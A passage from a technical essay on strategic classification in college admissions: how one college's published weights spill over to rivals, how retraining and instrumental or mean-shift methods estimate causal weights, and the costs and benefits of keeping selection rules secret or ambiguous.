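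Reversing the original change shows the effect of a negative λ. Suppose the college has been using θ^AO and a regulator makes it publish θ\* instead. The effort gain is then −0.914. With the admission function unchanged, 93% of applicants lose some chance of admission, and at most 79% lose more than 10 points. These applicants lose because they have less reason to work under the causal weights and the college doesn't lower its standard to match. A regulator that judged rules only by how many people lose admission chance would block a move to the weights that Vo and colleagues treat as fair.

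The condition on α is also unlikely to hold in practice. Suppose that unobserved influences are unrelated to baselines, and that baselines are independent and equally spread out, as the bound assumes. For a college that fills a fixed share of places, the best selection weights then point in the direction of θ\*. The condition with k greater than γ requires EEᵀθ\* to point in that direction too. In that case θ^AO and θ\* differ only in length, and the bound measures only a change of scale.

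The two rules can differ in direction while selecting and motivating agree only if baselines reveal something about unobserved influences. In the running example, this would happen if each extra standard deviation on the baseline test came with unobserved strengths worth 1.2 in later performance, three times the test's own effect of 0.4. Other combinations also work, but they all require what test scores reveal about students to match how easily students can raise them, and nothing about schools or tests makes such a match likely.

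Vo and colleagues also assume that base performance is linear in the weights, which they justify as an approximation over a small range. Their plots of simulated data show that the relationship isn't fully linear, though their θ^AO still gave the college the best results. Under ranking selection, doubling all the weights admits the same people and leaves base performance unchanged, so base performance can't be linear across weight vectors of different lengths.

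This assumption matters for finding θ^AO but not for the inequality. A college that finds its preferred weights another way can put them straight into the formula.

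## How one institution's weights change chances at another

Most applicants apply to several colleges and send all of them the same test score and school grades. If one college gives the test more weight, applicants who want to get in prepare more for the test, and the other colleges they apply to also receive the changed scores. An applicant's chances at a college can therefore change even though that college has not changed its own rule.

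### One effort for several rules

Vo and colleagues extend their model to applicants who care about several colleges at once. College j publishes weights θⱼ, which give the applicant a score of ŷⱼ there, and γⱼ measures how much the applicant values a higher score at that college. The applicant chooses effort a to maximise

Σγⱼŷⱼ − ½‖a‖².

One more unit of an activity can now raise the score at every college, so its benefit is the sum of the separate benefits. As before, the applicant adds effort until cost and benefit are equal, which gives

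a = Eᵀ(Σγⱼθⱼ).

Applicants respond as if there were a single rule whose weights were the sum of each college's published weights multiplied by the response strength for that college.

Economists call this situation "common agency". *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* (Zuo, 2026) studies a version in which several principals pay one agent according to the results of the agent's work. The payments add up, so the agent responds to the total. College places don't add up like this, because a student can enrol at only one college. Someone who is nearly certain of a place at their favourite college has little reason to work for the others, but in the model they work just as hard for them. Adding up the rewards is more realistic for applicants who are unsure of getting in anywhere.

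### The effect on a college that changes nothing

Suppose College 1 replaces its causal weights, θ₁\*, with its institution-optimal weights, θ₁^AO, while College 2 keeps its weights, θ₂. The effect on scores at College 2 follows in three steps:

1. An applicant with baseline b scores b·θ₂ + (Σγⱼθⱼ)ᵀEEᵀθ₂ at College 2.
2. College 1's switch changes only one term in the sum, γ₁θ₁. The baseline and the effort for other colleges are the same before and after, so they cancel.
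3. What remains is

change in ŷ₂ = γ₁(θ₁^AO − θ₁\*)ᵀEEᵀθ₂.

This spillover is the same for everyone with the same E and γ₁. If the spillover is zero or positive and College 2's admission function is monotone, nobody's chance at College 2 falls. Unlike the single-institution bound, this result doesn't require normally distributed baselines or a Lipschitz constant, because an applicant's baseline doesn't affect the change in score. Vo and colleagues list further conditions, including the one on α, but their proof uses them only to establish the spillover's sign.

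In the running example, θ₁\* is (0.4, 0.9), θ₁^AO is about (0.87, 0.49), γ₁ is 0.5, and a unit of test preparation raises the test score by 2. When College 1 switches from θ₁\* to θ₁^AO, applicants raise their test scores by 0.94 and let their grades fall by 0.20. Every college sees these changes but applies its own weights to them. College 2, with weights of (0.6, 0.7), scores every applicant 0.42 higher. College 3, which gives grades a weight of 1 and ignores the test, scores every applicant 0.20 lower.

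With a fixed standard, the applicants at each college all gain or all lose. If both colleges use the earlier logistic admission function, an applicant's chance rises from 50% to 60% at College 2 and falls from 50% to 45% at College 3. The logistic function's slope never exceeds 1/4, so no applicant loses more than about 5 percentage points at College 3. Unlike the single-institution bound, this limits each person's loss. A hard cutoff doesn't limit individual losses in this way. If half the applicants previously met College 3's cutoff, about 8% of applicants would lose their place and nobody would gain one.

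The spillover also changes students' later results, by an amount that depends on each college's causal weights. If College 3 publishes its causal weights, its students' later results fall by 0.20, the same amount as their scores. If it instead gave the test and grades weights of 0.5 each, College 1's rule would cause gaming at College 3, because College 3's forecasts would rise by 0.37 while results still fell by 0.20.

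All of these figures assume that applicants can work more for one college without working less for another, but their time is limited. If applicants to Colleges 1 and 2 have no spare time, and a unit of either activity takes equally long, extra test preparation has to replace schoolwork, and the rise at College 2 shrinks from 0.42 to 0.17. If the same is true of applicants to Colleges 1 and 3, the fall at College 3 grows from 0.20 to 0.34. Real spillovers are therefore probably less favourable than these figures, at least for applicants with full timetables.

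### When the other college has limited places

If College 2 or College 3 ranks its applicants and they all respond equally, the spillover adds the same amount to every score, so admissions there don't change. Students' later results still change, because what they have learned has changed. Similarly, in the model of *The Race for Elite Destinations*, if places were assigned by lottery, families would stop competing for position but could still invest in education that builds skills.

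Ranks do change if some applicants aren't interested in College 1. Suppose half of College 2's applicants also want to get into College 1 and the other half ignore it, with γ₁ = 0. Baselines are independent and standard normal, and College 2 admits the top half of its applicants. Under θ₁\*, those who want both colleges have an advantage at College 2 because the work they do for College 1 counts there too. They get in 67% of the time, compared with 33% for the others. After College 1 switches to θ₁^AO, the figures are 75% and 25%, so applicants who ignore College 1 lose an average of 8 percentage points.

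At College 3, the switch has the opposite effect, because applicants who also want College 1 now neglect their grades.

| College that keeps its weights | Change in scores of those who respond to College 1 | Fixed standard | Ranking, equal responses | Ranking, chance of those who ignore College 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| College 2 (0.6, 0.7) | +0.42 | No chance falls | No change | 33% → 25% |
| College 3 (0, 1) | −0.20 | No chance rises | No change | 41% → 45% |

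Admission chances can also change without any change in applicants' effort. *The Impact of Competition on Outcomes of Score-Based College Admissions* (Bentley, Sen and Ziani, 2026) models two universities whose applicants make no effort. Both universities use the same noisy score, but they set different cutoffs because they value academic ability and "soft skills" differently. Students admitted to both usually choose the more selective one.

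When two universities have similar cutoffs, a small change in one's preferences or cutoff can reverse which is more selective, and many students who would have enrolled at one then enrol at the other. Suppose 90% of students with offers from both choose the more selective university. If the university with the slightly lower cutoff raises it to just above its rival's, its share of these students rises from 10% to 90%. Bentley and colleagues prove that a university can gain both more students and better ones by becoming slightly harder to get into.

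In their model, the rival keeps its cutoff and enrols fewer students. A college that has to fill its places would need to make more offers. To fill 500 places, it needs 625 offers if 80% of admitted students accept, but 1,000 if half do. Some applicants would then get in because another college had become more attractive. This could offset the harm to people who ignore College 1, but the model, which covers only effort, can't show by how much.

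### The bound at a college with rivals

Rivals also affect the bound at College 1 itself. When College 1 changes its weights, it changes how much credit it gives for work that applicants do for other colleges. Vo and colleagues' extended bound has the same form as the original:

P(loss of chance at College 1 > M) ≤ Φ(−(M/L + λ)/(σ‖θ₁^AO − θ₁\*‖)).

The rivals' weights stay fixed in this comparison. Let r be the sum of γⱼθⱼ over all the rivals. The effort gain is now

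λ = γ₁(‖Eᵀθ₁^AO‖² − ‖Eᵀθ₁\*‖²) + rᵀEEᵀ(θ₁^AO − θ₁\*).

This formula follows the definition in the paper's appendix because the formula in the main text has a misprint. The first term is the gain from effort when there are no rival colleges. The second is the change in the credit applicants get for work they do for rival colleges. For example, if γ₃ is 0.5, applicants raise their grades by 0.5 for College 3. When College 1 cuts its weight on grades from 0.9 to 0.49, that work earns them 0.20 less credit at College 1.

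To keep λ from being negative, Vo and colleagues add a *similarity condition*, which every rival's weights must meet:

θⱼᵀEEᵀ(θ₁^AO − θ₁\*) ≥ 0.

The left-hand side is the spillover at college j divided by γ₁, so the condition also guarantees that College 1's switch doesn't lower anyone's chance at a rival with a fixed standard and a monotone admission function.

The table adds one rival at a time, with a response strength of 0.5 for each college. College 1 uses the logistic admission function.

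| Rival | Effort gain at College 1 | Share losing any chance at College 1 | Largest share losing more than 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | 7.2% | 1.8% |
| College 2 (0.6, 0.7) | 1.34 | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| College 3 (0, 1) | 0.71 | 13% | 3.8% |

College 3 fails the similarity condition, but λ is still positive and the inequality still holds. To cancel the effort gain, applicants would have to value a higher score at College 3 about four and a half times as much as one at College 1. This might be true if College 1 were a local college competing with a famous one, and up to 26% of the local college's applicants could then lose more than 10 points. If College 1 ranks its applicants, rivals don't affect the bound, because effort that everyone shares cancels out there too.

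Vo and colleagues interpret the condition as requiring applicants to want only colleges with sufficiently similar causal weights. It always holds when the rivals' causal weights are positive multiples of College 1's and all the colleges use either their causal or their institution-optimal weights. Otherwise, "similar" can be misleading, because the condition also depends on how easily applicants can change each covariate. In the example, a rival meets the condition if its weight on the test is at least 22% of its weight on grades. A rival with weights of (0.15, 0.9) does not meet it, even though those weights are closer to College 1's causal weights than College 2's are. A regulator would need to know E as well as the causal weights to tell applicants which colleges are similar enough.

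### When colleges react to one another

The comparison so far holds the rivals' rules fixed, but a rival that sees different applicants may want different weights. Vo and colleagues avoid this problem with an *additive assumption*, which says that a college's base performance is the sum of one part that depends on its own weights and another that depends on its rivals' weights. Rivals can then make the college's students stronger or weaker, but they can't change which weights are best for it. Each college's best weights therefore follow the same formula as for a single college, with its own α, γ and θ\*.

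Their simulation with two colleges is consistent with this. The first college did best with its estimated θ^AO, whichever of the three tested rules the second college used. θ^AO beat the causal weights by 0.023, 0.016 and 0.016 in average grades. The additive assumption implies that these differences should be equal, but the standard error of each average was almost 0.03, so this is a weak test.

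The assumption is doubtful because the effect of one college's weights can depend on its rival's. A heavy weight on grades may work very well if the rival ignores grades, but it brings in fewer strong students if the rival also favours high grades, because the two colleges then compete for the same students. In Bentley and colleagues' model, a university's results can jump when its cutoff passes its rival's. The position of that jump depends on both cutoffs, so a sum of two separate parts can't produce it. As with one college, though, a failure of the assumption affects only the choice of θ^AO, not the spillover formula or the inequality.

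Without the additive assumption, colleges could keep adjusting to each other indefinitely. In *The Reflexivity Threshold*, Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) study institutions that repeatedly refit their rules to data shaped by everyone's previous rules. They use a matrix of influences, where the entry in row i and column j is an upper bound on how far institution i's best rule can move when institution j's rule moves by one unit. If the matrix's spectral radius, which measures how much influences grow as they pass around the network, is below 1, the rules settle into a unique stable set.

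For two colleges that react only to each other, the spectral radius is the square root of the product of the two influences. If College 1's best weights move by up to 2 units for each unit of change at College 2, and College 2's move by up to 0.4 units for each unit of change at College 1, the product is 0.8. This is below 1, so the rules settle even though College 1 may change its weights by more than College 2 did. If College 2 ignored College 1, the rules would settle however strongly College 1 reacted. Under the additive assumption, neither college's best weights depend on the other's, so no repeated adjustment is needed.

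Mahrous and Di Pietro construct cases above the threshold in which every method that relies on an institution's own information keeps accumulating losses for a long time. These are worst cases, and other systems above the threshold may still settle.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows a weaker kind of stability when each institution uses a "no-regret" method, which over time does about as well on average as the best single rule would have done in hindsight. No institution could then lower its prediction error much, averaged over the rules they have all used, by switching to a different rule on its own, but applicants could still face rules that change every year.

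Stable rules can also be wasteful for applicants. *Signaling Design* (2025) models schools that choose their fees and how closely to monitor students' work. In the model, a single school maximises social welfare, but competing schools never do. They monitor work more closely to attract able students, who then work harder to prove their ability.

Employers may not choose their rules separately. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) points out that when employers buy their screening software from the same vendor, the shared software links an applicant's results across all of them. The spillover formula assumes that one institution changes its weights while the others keep theirs. If a vendor instead changes the weights for every employer at once, an applicant whose baseline fits the new weights poorly can lose chances at all of them.

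## Learning from applicants who have already responded

To calculate the bound on lost admission chances, a college or regulator needs the causal weights, θ\*, and the matrix γEEᵀ, which gives the change in applicants' covariates for any change in the published weights. Nobody observes either one, so the college has to estimate both from applicants who knew its rule and responded to it.

The college can estimate the matrix γEEᵀ by comparing applicants' average covariates under different published weights, since everyone who applies submits covariates. If raising the weight on the test by 0.1 raises the average test score by 0.2 and leaves grades unchanged, the first column of γEEᵀ is (2, 0). With a single college, the bound does not require separate estimates of γ and E. The causal weights are harder to estimate, because family background can affect both covariates and later grades, and because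 the college sees later grades only for the students it admits.

### Retraining

A college whose forecasts go wrong will usually refit its formula to the latest records, publish the new weights and repeat. Perdomo and colleagues analyse this habit with their distribution map, D(θ), the population that results from publishing θ. The average loss on that population is the *performative risk*:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

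Here z is one person's covariates and outcome, and ℓ is the loss, such as the squared forecast error. The weights affect PR(θ) through both the forecast and the population. They are *optimal* if they minimise PR(θ). They are *stable* if no other weights would forecast better on the population that results from using them, so a college that refits its formula on that population gets the same weights.

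Stable weights need not be optimal. In one of the paper's examples, a coin's bias depends on the forecast and on a feature X, which is +1 or −1. To use illustrative numbers, suppose the forecast probability of heads is ½ + θX and the true probability is ½ + 0.2X + 0.2θX. The stable weight θ is 0.25, where the forecast matches the true probability. The optimal weight is 0.33, because a more extreme forecast makes the coin more biased and therefore easier to predict.

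Whether retraining reaches stable weights depends on how strongly the population reacts. A distribution map is *ε-sensitive* if

W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖

for any two sets of weights. W₁ is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that people's data would have to move to turn one population into the other.

The convergence theorem also needs a well-behaved loss. The loss must curve upwards in θ at least as fast as a parabola with curvature c, and its slope in θ may change by at most β when the weights or one person's data move by one unit. Refitting then multiplies the distance to the stable weights by at most εβ/c each time. If

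ε < c/β,

retraining converges to a single stable set of weights. If the loss itself also changes by at most K when one person's data move by one unit, every stable set lies within 2Kε/c of every optimal one.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining can fail if any one of the convergence conditions is missing. For example, suppose the outcome is 1 whenever the published forecast is below ½ and 0 otherwise. A forecaster who keeps refitting will alternate between forecasts of 0 and 1 forever.

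### Sensitivity in the linear model

When a college in the linear model replaces θ′ with θ, every applicant's covariates shift by γEEᵀ(θ − θ′). The population of covariates moves by exactly the length of that vector, which gives

ε = γ‖EEᵀ‖,

where ‖EEᵀ‖ is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. In the running example, γ is 0.5 and ‖EEᵀ‖ is 4, so ε is 2. Including the shift in later outcomes raises it to about 2.16. Moving from θ\* to θ^AO shifts the covariates by 0.97, within the limit of 2 × 0.625 = 1.25.

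Since β can't be smaller than c, the convergence condition requires ε to be below 1, and the running example fails it for every loss function. Retraining by ordinary regression still converges almost immediately in that example, as the next calculation shows. This is possible because the condition is strict enough to ensure convergence even for the worst population with a given ε, and the linear model is far from the worst.

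Sensitivity limits how far a population moves, but it is a poor guide to any one person's admission chance. If nobody could respond to the rule, ε would be zero. Replacing θ\* with θ^AO would still change the admission chance of the earlier applicant whose test score is two standard deviations below average and whose grades are two above. Under the logistic admission function, it would fall from 73% to 32% because the college would weigh the same record differently.

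### Stable weights that aren't causal

Suppose the college sees later grades for every applicant and fits a regression with an intercept, a constant added to every forecast. Regression weights depend on how covariates and outcomes vary between people. If all applicants have the same E and γ, responding to the rule adds the same amount to everyone's covariates and leaves that variation alone. Whatever weights the college published, the regression therefore returns

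θ\* + Σ⁻¹Cov(b, o).

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the baselines, and o stands for the unobserved influences on later grades. The second term is the *confounding*, the effect that is attributed to the covariates but comes from background correlated with them.

Vo and colleagues' simulated students show how large it can be. Disadvantaged students have average baselines of 800 on the test and 1.8 in grades, while advantaged students average 1,000 and 2.2. Within each group, the spread is 200 for the test and 0.5 for grades. Unobserved influences add an average of 0.5 to the later grades of disadvantaged students and 1.5 to those of advantaged students. As before, the causal weights are 0 for the test and 0.5 for grades.

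Suppose the groups are equally large, the spreads are standard deviations, and scores aren't clipped to the permitted range. The baseline variances are then 50,000 for test scores and 0.29 for grades, and the covariance between the two is 20. The covariance with the unobserved influences is 50 for test scores and 0.1 for grades. The formula therefore gives grades a weight of 0.78 instead of 0.5 and each test point a weight of 0.0009, so 100 test points appear to add 0.09 of a grade point although they have no effect.

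Retraining doesn't correct this. Suppose nobody has responded yet and the college publishes the fitted weights. With the simulation's E and γ = 1, applicants raise their grades by 0.78, which adds 0.61 to their forecasts but only 0.39 to their later grades. The next refit gives the same weights but lowers the intercept by 0.22 to make the forecasts right on average again, and later refits change neither.

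These weights are fine for forecasting. They are even optimal in the sense of Perdomo and colleagues, because a response shared by all applicants doesn't change the spread of the errors, and the intercept removes the average error. But it is a mistake to read 0.78 as the benefit of raising a student's grades by a point, or to use the fitted weights in place of θ\* in the bound, and more data from the same process won't reveal either mistake.

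### Changes in the rule as an instrument

Harris and colleagues get around confounding by using variation that has nothing to do with background, namely changes in the published weights. Statisticians call such a source of variation an *instrument*. The weights must satisfy three conditions:

- They change applicants' covariates.
- They affect later outcomes only through those covariates.
- They are independent of applicants' baselines, E and unobserved influences.

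The college can then use a method called two-stage least squares:

1. Regress the submitted covariates on the published weights. The slopes estimate γEEᵀ.
2. Regress the later outcomes on the published weights. The slopes estimate γEEᵀθ\*.
3. Multiply the second estimate by the inverse of the first, which leaves θ\*.

In the running example, raising the published weight on the test by 0.1 raises test scores by 0.2 and later outcomes by 0.08. Dividing 0.08 by 0.2 gives the test's causal weight, 0.4. Raising the weight on grades by 0.1 raises grades by 0.05 and outcomes by 0.045, so the causal weight of grades is 0.9. Background does not bias these estimates because applicants who face different weights have the same background on average.

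Applicants can differ in E, since the method needs only the average of EEᵀ. But they must be able to change each covariate separately, or the last step has no unique answer. A college would violate the independence condition by putting more weight on the test in years when it expected applicants from stronger schools.

In simulations with 5,000 applicants, the instrument's estimates converged to the true weights, while the ordinary regression estimate stayed at about 0.05 of a grade point per 100 test points. This is lower than the 0.09 calculated above, probably because changes in the rule caused much of the variation in the simulated test scores, which reduced the confounding.

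The requirement that the rule work only through visible covariates fails in the earlier motorcycle licence example, where the recklessness that comes with learning to ride outweighs the licence's benefit. If an insurer rewarded the licence, each additional licence would come with one extra unit of cost. The instrumental-variable estimate of the licence's causal weight would be −1, when the true weight is +1.

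For an insurer that only wants fewer accidents, −1 is the more useful number. Shavit and colleagues estimate this kind of total effect directly. They publish a rule with all weights at zero, then one rule for each covariate that rewards only that covariate, and compare the average outcome under each of these with the average under the zero-weight rule. Each difference gives one entry of γEEᵀθ\*, including any effect through things the institution can't see. With d covariates this takes d + 1 rounds, and the institution doesn't need to know E beforehand.

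Those entries are enough to find the weights that motivate applicants best and to check whether a rule meets the proposed regulation that applicants' responses must raise their actual outcomes. The bound on admission chances requires θ\* itself, and to estimate it Shavit and colleagues have to assume that the institution sees every covariate that affects the outcome. In their procedure, the institution measures how applicants respond, publishes the single rule that should produce the most informative data, and then runs an ordinary regression. Unobserved family background would bias that regression just as it biases retraining.

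### Why admission breaks the instrument

Harris and colleagues assume that the college sees later outcomes for everyone it scores. If it sees outcomes only for admitted students, changing the weights also changes whose outcomes it sees.

When the simulated college admits the top half of applicants by test score alone, 69% of the new students come from the advantaged group. The share is 66% with grades alone and 74% with a combined rule that counts 320 test points as much as one grade point. Advantaged students' later grades are a full point higher for reasons outside the formula. Switching from grades alone to the combined rule therefore raises the unobserved part of the average student's later grades by about 0.08, without any change in effort. Two-stage least squares would attribute that 0.08 to the change in covariates.

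The published weights are independent of background among all applicants but not among admitted students, because both help determine who gets in. Statisticians call this *selection bias*. Vo and colleagues isolated it by running the method of Harris and colleagues on two samples from the same simulated applicants. The estimates were unbiased when the sample was a random quarter of each round, but biased when it was the top quarter by score. In a separate test, the errors grew as the college became more selective.

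The random sample also suggests a remedy. A college could fill some of its places by lottery and apply the instrument to those students alone, though it would then admit some people it would otherwise have rejected.

### Mean-shift linear regression

Vo and colleagues propose a method that keeps the admitted class the same while changing how hard people work. The college ranks applicants under weights θ in one round and under kθ in another, where k is any positive number other than 1. If everyone responds equally, the ranking depends only on baselines, and multiplying every weight by k doesn't change it. The two admitted classes therefore have the same distribution of baselines and unobserved influences, and subtracting one average from the other removes both:

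change in average outcome = (change in average covariates) · θ\*.

Each pair of rounds gives one such equation. With two covariates, the college needs at least two pairs whose weights are in different proportions. The table shows two pairs for the running example. All changes are averages among admitted students, ignoring sampling error.

| Published weights (test, grades) | Change in test score | Change in grades | Change in later outcome |
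|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.4), then (0, 0.8) | 0 | +0.20 | +0.18 |
| (0.3, 0.3), then (0.6, 0.6) | +0.60 | +0.15 | +0.375 |

The first row gives a causal weight on grades of 0.18/0.20 = 0.9. In the second row, grades account for 0.15 × 0.9 = 0.135 of the rise in outcomes. The remaining 0.24 comes from the test, so its causal weight is 0.24/0.60 = 0.4. If the college has more pairs than covariates, it regresses the changes in outcomes on the changes in covariates.

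A single pair is enough to check whether a rule meets the proposed regulation. The change in outcome equals (k − 1)γθᵀEEᵀθ\*, so if the college doubles its weights and its students' later results rise, applicants' responses to that rule are improving their outcomes. A regulator could require this test without knowing θ\*.

In simulations with one college, the estimates converged on the true weights, while ordinary regression and two-stage least squares both stayed biased. The method also remained accurate when the college admitted a smaller share of applicants. The simulated applicants satisfied the method's assumptions, though, and real ones may not:

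- **Ranking.** Under a fixed standard, doubling the weights would change how many people pass, and the two admitted classes would differ.
- **The same kind of applicants in both rounds.** If the second year's applicants come from better schools, the method credits the difference to effort.
- **Equal responses.** In the earlier example where half the applicants had tutors, 69% of that half got in. Doubling the weights doubles the tutors' effect relative to baseline scores, and the figure rises to 84%. If tutored students also come from advantaged backgrounds, the confounding returns.
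- **Applicants who value the score itself.** Doubling every weight doesn't change how anyone ranks, so applicants who care only about getting in have no reason to change their effort.

That last assumption looks the weakest. If effort doesn't change, neither do the covariates, and the college learns nothing from the pair. The method would suit a college that also used forecast grades to award scholarships, because a larger weight would then be worth more money. Otherwise, the college could keep its weights and make admission more valuable, for example by offering more financial aid to everyone it admits. That would increase γ and leave the ranking unchanged, as long as it didn't attract different applicants.

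### A protocol for rival colleges

When there are several colleges, a college that rescales its weights correctly can still end up with a different class. Suppose College A doubles its weights while College B shifts weight from grades to the test. College B then makes offers to different people, some of whom would otherwise have gone to College A. As a result, College A's students differ between the two rounds in ways that College A can't correct for on its own.

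Vo and colleagues therefore propose a *cooperative protocol*. In the same two rounds, every college ranks its applicants and multiplies its own weights by a positive number. This number can differ between colleges, and it can be 1, so a college that keeps its weights unchanged also complies. Every applicant's offers then depend on their baseline in the same way in both rounds. The protocol also requires that students with the same offers choose between them in the same way, regardless of their scores. Each college's class then keeps the same mix of students, so the college can estimate its own causal weights by subtraction.

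This assumption about choices is strong. If two students have the same offers, the one who excels at mathematics may prefer the college with the better mathematics department, while the one with higher grades in history may not.

In simulations with two colleges, both obtained unbiased estimates when they rescaled their weights in the same rounds, but neither did when they followed different schedules. With three colleges, Vo and colleagues compared cooperation among all three with cooperation between only two. After 100 rounds, the third college's estimates were much more accurate if it had joined, and the other two colleges' estimates improved as well. So a college has some reason to join, but if it refuses, the other colleges' estimates are less accurate. Vo and colleagues suggest that a regulator run the protocol.

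### The price of experimenting

These methods require a college to vary its rule in order to learn, and some applicants will lose a place because of the rule in force when they applied. For example, a college that admits the top half of applicants might use the procedure of Shavit and colleagues, ranking by test scores alone in one round and by grades alone in another. If test scores and grades are independent and normally distributed, 25% of applicants would get in under the first rule but not the second, and another 25% under the second but not the first. If the two sets of weights were only 10 degrees apart, each figure would be about 3%.

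Harris and colleagues concede that random rules may seem unfair and suggest that institutions choose an acceptable amount of variation. But a college learns less from small variations. Their upper bound on the estimation error is inversely proportional to the variance of the weights and to the square root of the number of applicants. A college that halved the standard deviation of its weights could need up to sixteen times as many applicants for the same guarantee.

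Rescaling the weights is less disruptive because nobody's rank changes within a pair of rounds, but doubling them quadruples the effort applicants put into responding. Ranks still change from one pair to the next because each pair requires weights in different proportions.

The same shortage of data limits small rescalings. Suppose a college ranks the simulated students by grades alone, admits 500 in each round and already knows that the test has no effect. If it raises the weight on grades from 0.5 to 1, grades rise by half a point, and the college can estimate the causal weight of 0.5 with a standard error of about 0.065. If it raises the weight only to 0.55, grades rise by 0.05 and the standard error is about 0.65, which makes the estimate useless. Matching the precision of the larger change would take a hundred times as many students.

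Colleges also have to wait years for results. Shavit and colleagues say their methods make most sense when outcomes arrive soon after decisions, as with short-term creditworthiness. A college that admits once a year would need four years of admissions for two pairs of rounds, plus another year to see the last students' grades. Changing the weights every year could also weaken the response the college is trying to measure, because pupils who start preparing years ahead won't work towards weights they expect to change.

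An institution could use several rules in the same year on separate groups of applicants, as Shavit and colleagues suggest for their own procedure. This is faster than changing the rule each year and avoids differences between years, but two people with identical records could get different decisions. Many applicants would probably object to that more than to an annual change.

The college may gain little from estimating the causal weights, θ\*, since ordinary regression weights worked just as well for it in the single-college simulation. θ\* is more useful to applicants and regulators, who can see from it which kinds of work improve later outcomes and whose admission chances a rule reduces. Without regulation, a college will probably keep retraining, so regulators who want the causal weights may have to require the experiments and decide how much unequal treatment to allow.

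## Publishing only part of the rule

A college can publish less detail than its exact weights and leave applicants to infer the rest. The table lists five options for a college that scores applicants on a test and school grades.

| Option | Example | What an applicant can work out |
|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure | The college publishes its weights and cutoff | The decision for any record they might submit |
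| Partial disclosure | It publishes several rules, of which it will use one | The best and worst score a record could get |
| Individual explanation | It tells a rejected applicant that 0.2 more grade points would have been enough | The decision for one or two records, and little about any others |
| Randomised rule | It publishes two rules and tosses a coin for each applicant | The chance of admission for any record, but not the decision |
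| Secrecy | It publishes nothing | Only what rumours and past decisions suggest |

### The argument for secrecy

The usual argument for institutions keeping their rules secret is that publishing a rule lets people game it, and gaming makes decisions less accurate.

Secrecy limits gaming while applicants act alone, but they can often work out a hidden rule together. Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, simulated people who face a hidden rule and share their results, with 5% of the reports wrong. On credit card fraud data, the hidden rule did well at first, but within 100 reports its accuracy had fallen to what it would have been if everyone had known the rule. A large college makes thousands of decisions a year, so its applicants could collect 100 reports quickly.

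Gaming doesn't always lower accuracy. If it raises every applicant's score by the same amount, the same people get in, as long as the college ranks applicants or raises its cutoff by that amount. Some applicants also respond to a rule by really improving, and keeping the rule secret discourages that as well as gaming.

Hiding the rule can do more harm than gaming does. To set a good cutoff, a college has to predict how applicants will respond, which is hard if it doesn't know what they believe the cutoff is. In the earlier example with standard normal baselines, applicants will raise their scores by up to 1, so a published cutoff of 2 admits the 16% with baselines of at least 1. If the college wants to admit those applicants but keeps the cutoff of 2 secret, and applicants believe it is 1, those with baselines between 1 and 2 see no need to raise their scores, and the college rejects them.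 They are 14% of all applicants and most of those the college wanted.

A college that knew about this mistaken belief could set a secret cutoff just above 1 and admit almost exactly the right people, but only until applicants found out.

Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) defined the "price of opacity" as the accuracy an institution loses by hiding its rule. In their model, people estimate the hidden rule from decisions they have observed. According to Geary and Gouk's summary, the loss can be considerable under certain assumptions.

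Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, study an institution that is still learning which rule to use. Applicants arrive one at a time, and the institution can change its rule after each one. If it hides the current rule, applicants respond to a weighted average of earlier rules. Each rule in the average has m times the weight of the next newer one, where m is between 0 and 1. Hiding the rule can then multiply the worst-case number of mistakes by up to roughly

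k/(1 − m),

where k is the largest number of different original records that applicants could turn into the same submitted record.

When m = 0.9, 1/(1 − m) is 10. The newest rule then makes up only about a tenth of the average, so applicants' beliefs lag well behind the institution's changes. The factor k comes from applicants who misjudge the rule, change their records and fail anyway. Under a published rule, someone who can't pass has no reason to change anything, so an institution that wrongly rejects them still sees their original record.

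Shao and colleagues prove that each factor is unavoidable in the worst case, assuming that some available rule would make no mistakes if the institution always used it. An institution that already knew this rule could use it and make no mistakes, whether or not it published the rule. The penalty therefore applies to institutions that keep changing their rules while they learn.

### Publishing a set of possible rules

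Full disclosure isn't always best for the institution. In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, an institution announces a set of possible rules and privately chooses one. The paper assumes that applicants are cautious and make an effort only if it will get them past every rule in the set. For example, a firm might announce that its coding interview will cover either problem-solving or algorithms. Applicants who are good at only one must learn the other or risk failing, which favours those who are already good at both.

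In the simplest version, the college hides only the cutoff. In the example above, 50% of applicants get in when the college publishes a cutoff of 1. If it says only that the cutoff is between 1 and 1.5, cautious applicants aim for 1.5, and those with baselines below 0.5 give up. With a true cutoff of 1, the share admitted falls to 31%. The 9% of applicants with baselines between 1 and 1.5 work to reach 1.5, though they would have passed anyway. The paper proves that this kind of ambiguity has the same effect on decisions as making it harder for applicants to raise their scores, so it can't raise the best achievable accuracy above what it would be if nobody responded.

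Keeping applicants uncertain about the weights can make selection more accurate than publishing a single rule. Applicants who don't know which of several rules will be used have to satisfy all of them, and no single set of weights could express that combined requirement. On artificial data built to suit such a requirement, a rule trained as if nobody would respond to it was 62.9% accurate once people did. A published rule that anticipated responses was 88.4% accurate. Accuracy rose to 94.5% with two candidate rules and 99.2% with three.

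More ambiguity can also make things worse. If the institution keeps the same rule, adding more possible rules to the published set can only raise the social burden on qualified people. If it also changes its rule to suit the larger set, the burden may fall, though in one simulation it fell at first and then rose. On American employment records, accuracy levelled off after a moderate amount of ambiguity. When the experimenters trained a rule for full disclosure and blurred its weights afterwards, accuracy soon dropped to 50%, no better than guessing. A college therefore shouldn't expect to benefit from just publishing vague ranges around its existing formula.

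An institution with full control over the set of possible rules it announces could stop all effort by including a rule and its exact opposite, since nobody can satisfy both. In the paper's model, a regulator therefore limits which sets the institution may announce. Geary and Gouk also find that the advantage of ambiguity disappears once people can tell which rule in the set the institution is using, though people may have to probe deliberately to find out.

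### Partial disclosure in the laboratory

*Priority Transparency, Admission Chances, and Information Acquisition in School Choice* (Artemov and Pan, 2026) used human participants to compare full, partial and no disclosure of each student's place in the admission queue. The study did not disclose the weights of a formula, so its evidence on selection rules is indirect.

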